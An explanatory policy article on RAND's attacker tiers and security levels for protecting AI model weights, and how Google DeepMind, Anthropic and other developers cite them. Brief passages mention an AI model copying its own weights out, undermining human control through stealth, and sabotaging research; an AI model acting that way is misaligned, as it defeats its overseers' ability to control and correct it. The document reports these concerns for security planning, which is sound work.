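# How AI developers adopt RAND's attacker tiers without its benchmark security measures

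## What RAND defined: attackers, security levels and lists of measures

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter item, describes them as representing everything the model has learned. Someone who copies a language model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, usage logs and account bans do not apply. Security specialists call unauthorized copying of weights exfiltration. Developers lose oversight in a similar way when they give weights away. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that the use and misuse of such models are harder to monitor than those of models available only through a website or a programming interface (API).

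The usual reference on protecting model weights from theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, which the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit US research organization, published in May 2024. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run it. It might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irretrievably; the report cites press stories about Meta and Mistral.

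RAND (2024) concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best existing models) take up terabytes, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data is already public.

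AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards, including security, once a model crosses one. Anthropic published such a framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. These frameworks often described security by the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND observed that they had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Two security teams could read the same promise of protection from criminals and build quite different defences. RAND wanted to give developers and governments a common vocabulary that ties a class of attacker to a degree of protection and a set of safeguards.

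RAND based its vocabulary largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were national security officials, security industry figures, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into tiers, listed the ways to steal model weights, scored how feasible each was for each tier, and defined security levels with a list of measures for each.

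### Five tiers of attacker

RAND calls the tiers operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a stated effort.

| Tier | Size of the effort | What the attackers start with | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
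| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Many professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access to sensitive resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
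| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on, one year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

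The tiers classify operations, so one organization can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that they conduct only a handful at OC5. A promise to withstand "state hackers" could therefore refer to either tier, and their budgets differ by a factor of a hundred. The tiers' titles are only illustrative, so the definition applies where the two differ.

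RAND combined money, skill, staff and prior access into a single scale, on which each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it. The scale fits worst at OC3, which includes both disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs. These attackers have little in common, and the defences against them only partly overlap. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, and its list of measures for that level combines the defences needed against both.

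### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

An attack vector, in RAND's usage, is a method that directly helps an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or get them out. The report has 38, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code, for example through a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about
- compromising existing credentials, by tricking staff or cracking passwords
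- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a forgotten and poorly protected copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining access to isolated networks or hidden data
- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates

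RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that are not public. The list's breadth matters because attackers can reach the same target through different vectors, and even excellent software security doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each tier. These are some of the rows:

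| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
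| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score stands for a range of probabilities that an attack succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20–40 percent, and so on in equal steps to a 5, which means more than 80 percent. The score applies to one operation against one target, an average technology company with only the security that every such company has. For an attack on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume that the target has that defence. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when further steps remain.

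The numbers are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so Nevo and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The experts agreed fairly closely on ordinary hacking and on the three lower tiers, but they disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 and about methods that few people outside intelligence agencies see, such as side-channel attacks.

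The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including all five in the AI-specific category. One of these is distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, imitating its abilities without copying the weight file. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A panel that scored this vector today would have evidence that RAND's experts lacked, although a few campaigns are not enough to refute an estimate of 20–40 percent.

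### Five security levels, and where a measure goes

RAND defined a security level for each tier of attacker. Each level is the security a system needs to withstand operations of the tier with the same number.

| Level | A system at this level ... |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attackers make a moderate effort or pick no particular target (OC2) |
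| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations to which the most capable states and institutions give top priority (OC5) |

RAND's definitions of the security levels are hedged, and none guarantees that the weights are safe. SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" of the operations in their tier, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection. (RAND thought SL5 was impossible to achieve in 2024, and expected that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.) The definitions attach no percentage to "likely" or "most", so a developer could meet SL4 and still face a substantial risk from a state that tries repeatedly. Suppose a single OC4 operation has a 2 percent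 chance of success against a well-defended developer (an invented figure). Most people would say that the developer can likely thwart it, but thirty independent attempts would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one success.

Insiders belong to OC3, so SL2 is not meant to withstand them, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for an SL2 system.

RAND collected candidate measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its experts, and used a rule to help sort them into security levels. A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, meaning they would succeed with it more than about one time in five against a company with ordinary defences.

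Side-channel attacks are an example of the rule. They read secrets from the physical by-products of computing, such as electromagnetic emissions, sound or the time a calculation takes. OC1, OC2 and OC3 each score 1 for these attacks, so the rule gives no reason to list side-channel measures at SL1, SL2 or SL3. OC4 scores 2, so the first such measures should appear at SL4, and they do. Under the SL4 list, the machines that hold the weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. OC5 scores 3, and under the SL5 list the developer also adds noise and time delays to the protected machines' outside connections, so that an eavesdropper learns less from them.

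Bribery also fits the rule. Its score rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, and SL3 is the first level to include an insider-threat program with background checks on all employees.

Other entries fit less neatly. Portable devices planted by an attacker, such as a doctored USB cable, score 2 even for amateurs, which would put the countermeasure at SL1. Yet the first measure that mentions this danger, training staff never to plug in an untrusted cable or device, is on the SL2 list, and routine sweeps of the data center for unauthorized devices start only at SL3. The scores informed the lists, but RAND's researchers repeatedly went back to the experts and adjusted the lists to account for how measures interact, the need for several layers of defence in case one fails, and considerations that belong to no single vector. They describe this as general engagement with feedback, without a strict formula.

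RAND looked for a reasonable compromise where the experts disagreed. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted the whole list to be a little stricter or looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. The disagreement was more fundamental above SL3, where some were convinced that the SL3 list would already stop every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

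Another limit of the scores is that they describe attacks on a company with ordinary defences. They can be used to identify which attacks deserve a countermeasure, but not to estimate how often an attacker would still succeed once a developer had put every measure on a list in place. So the inference that a developer that has done everything on the SL3 list can likely thwart OC3 rests on expert judgement. RAND presents it that way, saying the lists contain what it "estimated to make up the minimum requirements" for each level.

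### How the lists build on one another

RAND calls each list a benchmark, meaning a set of concrete measures against which a developer can compare its own security, not a test of an AI model's abilities. Each measure is a control, a specific safeguard such as requiring two people to approve a change. The controls cover the storage of the weights, the company's wider network, its staff and suppliers, and the size of the security team, which should reach about 100 people at SL4.

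From SL2 upwards, every benchmark opens with the same entry: the organization has implemented all the controls of the levels below. The levels are therefore cumulative, and many entries are stricter versions of an earlier one. A few examples:

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | Staff need a hardware security key for sensitive actions; the whole relevant development team may have access | At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code; caps of 100, 50 or 20 people apply, depending on the kind of access | Changes to the code that reaches the weights wait, for example for 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them |
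| Isolation | The weights stay on servers and off laptops | The weights sit on dedicated machines in a few central places, and staff work with them through interfaces that make copying hard | The weights sit in a physically separate setup, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave it |
| Independent security layers | No set number | Two | Four |

A security layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after attackers had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one layer fails, the whole system fails the test. The number of independent layers doubles again at SL5, to eight. RAND raises the number because a state can have many zero-days in reserve, while a criminal group may have one only now and then. The defender therefore has to assume that several layers will fail in the same operation.

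The isolation row depends on the weights being large. At SL3, a developer may let researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, provided that very little data can come out. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief using only this route would need nearly 300 years to copy a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy may be nearly as useful as the full one, so RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. That cuts the time to under 30 years.

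At SL4, hardware must enforce the bandwidth limit, for instance through low-bandwidth cables, so that an intruder who controls all the software still cannot exceed it. The limit must cover every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. RAND suggests an annual ceiling on the order of 5 percent of the size of the weights but says the right figure needs more research. At SL5, the weights may exist only inside a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built hardware modules that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no existing module of this kind.

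Even at SL3, the benchmark leaves some decisions to the developer. It lists three alternatives for working with the weights: the output-limited server, a narrow software interface that security staff have certified as hard to abuse, and a room with an isolated network and a ban on carrying electronic storage devices in or out. A security team may reject any of these as too weak or add others. RAND likewise offers the benchmarks as a whole as guidance for security teams, not as a standard.

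### A goal and a benchmark

A RAND security level consists of a goal and a benchmark. The goal specifies which attackers a system should withstand, but not how. The benchmark lists the controls that RAND and its experts thought such a system would need at a minimum. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, makes the same distinction between definitions of security thresholds and benchmarks for achieving them.

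Other work since 2024 has kept one part of RAND's framework and replaced another. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) keep the SL5 goal but write new requirements for it, arguing that AI data centers need standards that suit their use and can be updated. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can't be locked up as a single file. It keeps the five attacker tiers and, after an analysis of 44 attack vectors, matches them to five new security levels.

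People often use a level's number to refer only to its goal. In December 2026 Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a *Financial Times* story that placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's scale. Faisal explains level 3 by its goal, which is to keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing. Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether a company at level 3 has two independent security layers or a cap on how many people can copy the weights.

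A developer can also separate the security level from RAND's list of measures in its safety framework. It can set SL3 as the goal and choose its own controls, or it can implement RAND's SL3 list and still find that an insider can get past those measures. "SL3" in a framework may therefore refer to a class of attackers, to RAND's list, or to both, and the developer may be saying that it meets the level, aims for it, or only recommends it.

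## How Google DeepMind came to adopt the goals without the measures

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, all of which refer to RAND's levels. In 2024 it listed its own security measures and noted which RAND level each set roughly resembled. Since 2025 it has named a RAND level for each dangerous capability and stated that it means the level's goal, not RAND's measures.

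Google built the framework around capability thresholds that it calls Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Because Google tests its models only at intervals, it also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests.

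### Version 1.0: measures without assigned thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* first appeared on 17 May 2024 and defined five levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4. RAND's final report came out the same month, so Google matched these levels to RAND's interim report of 2023.

| Google's level | Aim | Measures | RAND level, "approximately" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls | Multi-factor authentication, basic access control, secure software development, red-team tests | None given |
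| 1: Controlled access | Orderly access lists; a record of each model's origins that nobody can forge | Limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models; development models kept apart from production models; locked-down storage; SLSA Build L3; hardened machine-learning tools | L3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Few people can reach the weights alone | Tools that block solo access outside the core research team, with exceptions for business need | L3–L4 |
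| 3: High-trust developer environments | Protection against theft by, or through the accounts of, those who keep solo access | Hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging | L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Humans generally cannot reach the weights, even with approval | Minimal trusted computing base; TPUs with confidential computing; dedicated hardware for valuable models | L5 |

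An access control list records which accounts may open a file. Maintaining it mostly means removing people who have changed jobs or never needed access. Locked-down storage extends the restriction to checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A late checkpoint can be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for showing where software came from. At Build Level 3, the build system signs a record of how it built the software, and the people who start the build cannot alter that record. For a model, the record would show which training job produced a set of weights. This mainly guards against tampering, such as swapping in altered weights. It could also help prevent theft, because a security team could tell that an unremarkable file was derived from a valuable model and needs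 the same protection.

A person has unilateral access if they can read or copy the weights without anyone else's approval. Level 2 limits this access to the core research team. Level 3 therefore locks down those researchers' workstations and adds logging. An attacker who had stolen a researcher's password would still have to get past the workstation's restrictions, and the logging would make copying easier to notice.

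At level 4, Google planned to rely on hardware. It would build confidential computing into its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator of the machine cannot read it. The protection holds only if all the hardware and software it depends on, called the trusted computing base, works correctly, so a smaller base leaves fewer places for a damaging flaw. Dedicated hardware keeps other teams' programs off the machines that hold the weights.

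Google's levels matched RAND's only loosely. The only measure Google added at its level 3 was a secure workstation, while RAND's final list for SL4 includes far more. Google's level 4 has three entries and corresponds to a RAND level that RAND thought nobody could reach in 2024. The term "Security Level 2" can also mislead, because in this version it means Google's own level, roughly RAND's L3 to L4, but in later versions it means a level aligned with RAND's SL2.

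Version 1.0 also had seven capability thresholds, which Google called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google did not assign a security level to any of them, leaving that to later mitigation plans that would "map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels described". The closest it came was in a separate table on safeguards for models in use, where one level included Security Level 2 as protection against misuse by Google's own staff.

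Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the test thresholds before mitigations "at appropriate levels" were ready. But the document did not specify which levels were appropriate, which weakened the commitment because an outsider could not have told whether the condition for a pause had been met.

### Version 2.0: levels without measures

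Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released in February 2025, recommends a RAND level for every misuse threshold and removes the table of measures. Google explains in the main text that it is referring to RAND's security principles "rather than the benchmarks (i.e. concrete measures) also described in the RAND report". It expects the measures needed for each level to "evolve substantially" because AI security is an area of active research.

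In a footnote, Google supports the disclaimer by quoting RAND's statement that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The quotation is fair, but in the same sentence RAND also asks security teams to let the lists inform their decisions. A team could do this by starting from RAND's list and departing from it where it had reason to. Google does not say in the disclaimer whether its own team does so.

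These are the thresholds and levels in version 2.0. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Recommended level | Google's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN: significantly helps a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties | SL2 | A leak could be highly damaging, but such attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Cyber autonomy: drastically cuts the cost of attacks on poorly defended organizations | SL2 | Theft could allow attacks at scale, but defences may improve too |
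| Cyber uplift: cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold | SL2 | Severe attacks could become more frequent, but again defences may improve |
| AI research uplift: substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt |
| AI research autonomy: fully automates AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable systems, perhaps with no effective defence against them |

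Google DeepMind weighs the harm from theft against what it calls costs to innovation, since strict security slows researchers down. In the two cyber rows, it gives the uncertain net harm of a theft as a reason not to recommend more than SL2. It argues partly that society can adjust after a theft, for instance by using AI to strengthen its defences. That argument fails for AI research, because a stolen model could produce new capabilities faster than society could adjust to them, and Google DeepMind recommends higher levels there.

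The CBRN row is harder to justify. Google's case for SL2 depends on the claim that the people who would gain most from the model are too weak to steal it. But they could download it if a criminal group or a disgruntled employee stole the weights and posted them online. Google itself mentions leaks as well as exfiltration in its rationale, yet SL2 is not meant to withstand either of these attackers. Google also can't rely on society adjusting, since it wrote in the next version that a leak would be so damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against.

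With version 2.0, outsiders could see for the first time which attackers Google thought a given model should withstand. Google's announcement, Google DeepMind (2025), describes the recommendations as a way to identify where the strongest efforts against exfiltration are needed. But version 2.0 also dropped the specific security measures that version 1.0 had published. Version 1.0 listed hardened machines for Google's core researchers, for example, though it didn't say when they were required. Version 2.0 recommends protection against criminal syndicates and insiders for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, but it names no specific controls that outsiders could ask Google about.

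Every level above the status quo in the old table was roughly equivalent to RAND's L3 or higher, while three of the five thresholds in the new table have SL2. This difference does not show that Google lowered its requirements, because Google had never tied the old levels to thresholds.

### Versions 3.0 and 3.1: the disclaimer stays and some measures return

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind began to use "security level" as its own label. In the main text, Google explains that these levels indicate "goals/principles in line with the corresponding level in the RAND framework". Google kept its statement that it does not mean RAND's benchmarks almost unchanged, but moved it to a footnote. A reader who skips the footnotes would not learn that Google sets those benchmarks aside.

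Other footnotes in version 3.0 restore some measures, in general terms. Security level 2 "may include" physical security, secure storage of models, protection of staff devices, and detection of suspicious activity, among other things. Level 3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and prevent data exfiltration. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and better data center security. The mention of unilateral access recalls version 1.0, but "prevent data exfiltration" does little more than restate the goal. Google uses "may" for every list, so it has not committed to any of these measures.

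Google's reasons also changed a little. It still recommended level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research, but it now expected the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods. Stolen weights alone would then be worth less to a thief, which Google treated as an argument against more expensive security. It also noted that protecting the weights helps prevent a model from copying itself out. Google conceded in a footnote that RAND had designed its framework for other threats, but said it was the most useful reference available.

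Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, raised the recommended level for the misuse thresholds. The new "Security Level 2+" starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The recommended levels have developed as follows:

| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
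| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | None assigned | SL2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None assigned | SL2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No such threshold | No such threshold | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | None assigned | SL3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | None assigned | SL4 | 4 | 4 |

The harmful manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, concerns models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.

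Google raised its CBRN security level without updating the rationale for it. It still argues that the people a CBRN-capable model would help most are unlikely to pose a threat to the weights at the level of RAND's OC3, the tier of criminal syndicates and insiders. Yet the new level, 2+, is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The increase makes more sense if Google now accepts that someone other than the people the model would help most might steal the weights.

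In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also began to describe its security measures as protection against unauthorized modification of the weights as well as theft. Concern about tampering was one reason for the signed model records of 2024, but version 3.1 does not bring back SLSA Build L3 or name any other standard for preventing it.

Google also became more open about how late it might choose its controls. Version 1.0 included preparing mitigation plans "in advance" as a core component. Version 3.1 calls the plans "proactive" instead, and Google explains that it may decide on specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. So the framework doesn't specify the controls for Google's own security team or for its readers.

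Version 3.1 adds a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. Google does not recommend a numbered security level for either.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes level 2+ and the new thresholds but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Version 3.1 is the newest that Google DeepMind lists, and the company's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon uses the Tracked Capability Levels introduced in it.

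### What Google recommends and what it undertakes

Google presents the levels as advice to every developer. In version 3.1, it describes each level as its assessment of "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply". If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the one with the weakest defences, so one company's strict security does little to protect the public. Google has said in every version since 2.0 that its recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them.

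In version 2.0, Google DeepMind went further and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It dropped that sentence from version 3.0 but kept part of the idea for level 4, which it still insists the whole field must take on.

Google's commitments for its own models have changed from version to version. In version 2.0, the pause from version 1.0 became something that a response plan "may involve". Version 3.0 replaced it with a test of acceptable risk. When a model has crossed a threshold, Google accepts the risk of developing or deploying it further if the weights have the recommended level of security, or if Google otherwise judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "if, for example",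 which made them only examples, but version 3.1 dropped "for example".

A Google model can pass this test in two ways, one of which is to meet a recommended security level. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, but the security condition also covers further development and internal use. This wider scope makes sense because a thief can copy unreleased weights.

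Google does not claim to meet a particular RAND level in any of the four versions of its framework. The closest it comes is saying that its overall security "may commonly exceed the baseline levels recommended here". Where the framework lists "SL3", Google is therefore recommending a level rather than describing its own data centers.

### Which thresholds Gemini models have reached

A recommended security level applies only once a model has crossed the relevant Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the card that Google published in February 2026, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. The result therefore did not trigger a recommended security level, although Google does apply some mitigations before a model crosses a threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google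 examines how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. That plan may consist of moving the alert threshold if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On those findings, neither AI research threshold has been crossed. One requires that AI progress has substantially accelerated, and the other requires that a model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Levels 3 and 4 therefore do not yet apply.

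That conclusion depends on a change of wording. In version 2.0, the lower research threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" to do so. Google also removed the example of a doubled rate. Google reasons that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can do. Under the older wording, evidence that progress had not accelerated would have been less decisive, because a model might have had the ability before anyone made full use of it.

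The new wording also recommends Level 3 only after AI progress has sped up. By then, a thief would already have had a chance to steal the model that caused the speedup. Whether the controls are in place before that depends on how early Google sets its alert threshold and how quickly it responds to an alert.

The February result is most likely to be out of date on cyber capability. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model of that name as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. If a Gemini 4 model crosses the cyber threshold, Google's framework recommends RAND level 2+ for its weights. The framework recommends no RAND level for a model that stays below every threshold.

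## How other developers name attackers and choose controls

Google DeepMind names a RAND level for each dangerous capability but doesn't adopt RAND's list of measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) names specific attackers and kinds of control. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also mentions a RAND level, but as advice to the whole industry. OpenAI lists controls in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) but names no RAND level there or in its older *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Microsoft (*Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025), xAI (*Risk Management Framework*, August 2025) and Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025) don't name one either.

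Companies rewrite these documents often, so each row of the table gives the date of the text it describes. A later version may differ.

| Developer and text | Attackers to stop | RAND level | Controls | Is security a condition of developing or releasing a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Those of the RAND level | 2+, 3 or 4, as a recommendation | A few, in general terms | Partly: the recommended level, or security that Google otherwise judges adequate |
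| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A list, with exclusions | None | Kinds of control, and a share of staff | Yes, for both |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026): own plan | No new list | None | Existing protections, security research, logging | No fixed level; some commitments to delay depend on competitors |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: advice to the industry | Up to groups backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 | A few examples | Not for Anthropic acting alone |
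| OpenAI (Apr 2025 and May 2026) | No tier of attacker | None | Yes, with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Yes, in the 2025 text: before release at "High" capability, during development at "Critical" |
| Microsoft (Feb 2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | None | Examples for two risk levels | Yes: a pause if Microsoft cannot mitigate a risk |
| xAI (Aug 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | None | Little detail | xAI presents the goal as already met |
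| Meta (Feb 2025) | None in particular | None | Limits on who has access | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" |

### Anthropic in 2025: a list of attackers

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. The ASL numbers are Anthropic's own, though they are easy to confuse with RAND's SL numbers. Anthropic says ASL-2 security "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is close to RAND's definition of SL2. The two scales differ more at level 3.

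Under version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a CBRN weapon, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights, and it specified which attackers it meant. The last column below gives the nearest RAND tier by RAND's definitions. Anthropic did not assign tiers itself.

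| Attacker | ASL-3 security | Nearest RAND tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacktivists and criminal hacker groups | In scope | OC2 to OC3 |
| Organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | In scope | OC3 |
| Employees with no access to the systems that process the weights | In scope | Below RAND's OC3 insider |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Out of scope | OC3 |
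| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | In scope | OC2 |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | OC4 to OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new zero-day attacks | Out of scope | OC4 |

Anthropic included some state programs and left out others because, like RAND, it considered the effort behind an attack as well as who was attacking. It left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning holds only if a state neither shares the stolen weights nor loses control of them.

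ASL-3 falls furthest short of the SL3 goal in its treatment of employees. SL3 is meant to stop insiders who already have access to sensitive resources. Anthropic promised robust controls only against what it called basic insider risk, meaning staff without even temporary access to systems that process weights. The promise therefore covered theft by a salesperson but not by a researcher who worked with the model's weights every day.

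Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion in a footnote to version 2.2, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explains in the changelog that its weapons scenarios involve many people using a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak (a prompt technique that reliably gets past a model's refusals) more likely than theft to lead to this. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they hardly affected the risk. Its automated research scenarios mostly concerned sabotage by the AI itself and did not generally depend on theft.

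Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but like Google in its case for SL2, it doesn't account for the fact that a single employee could post the weights online. A leak also can't be undone, unlike a jailbreak, which a company can patch.

### Which controls Anthropic named

Version 2.2 contains a set of things that Anthropic had to show before it could say it met ASL-3. It had to map the likely attackers and attack routes, bring its security into line with industry frameworks, plan audits, and document how a model would stay protected on a partner's machines. Under the heading of industry frameworks, Anthropic listed the kinds of control it expected to need:

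- physical security, encryption, access management, and as few people and systems as possible with access to the weights
- checks on software, hardware and suppliers, so that only trusted code runs
- log management, vulnerability testing and traps for intruders
- roughly 5–10 percent of employees in security or closely related work

Anthropic also said it would align "where appropriate" with existing guidance, citing RAND's 2024 report and advice from government security agencies as examples. The policy did not commit Anthropic to meeting any RAND benchmark.

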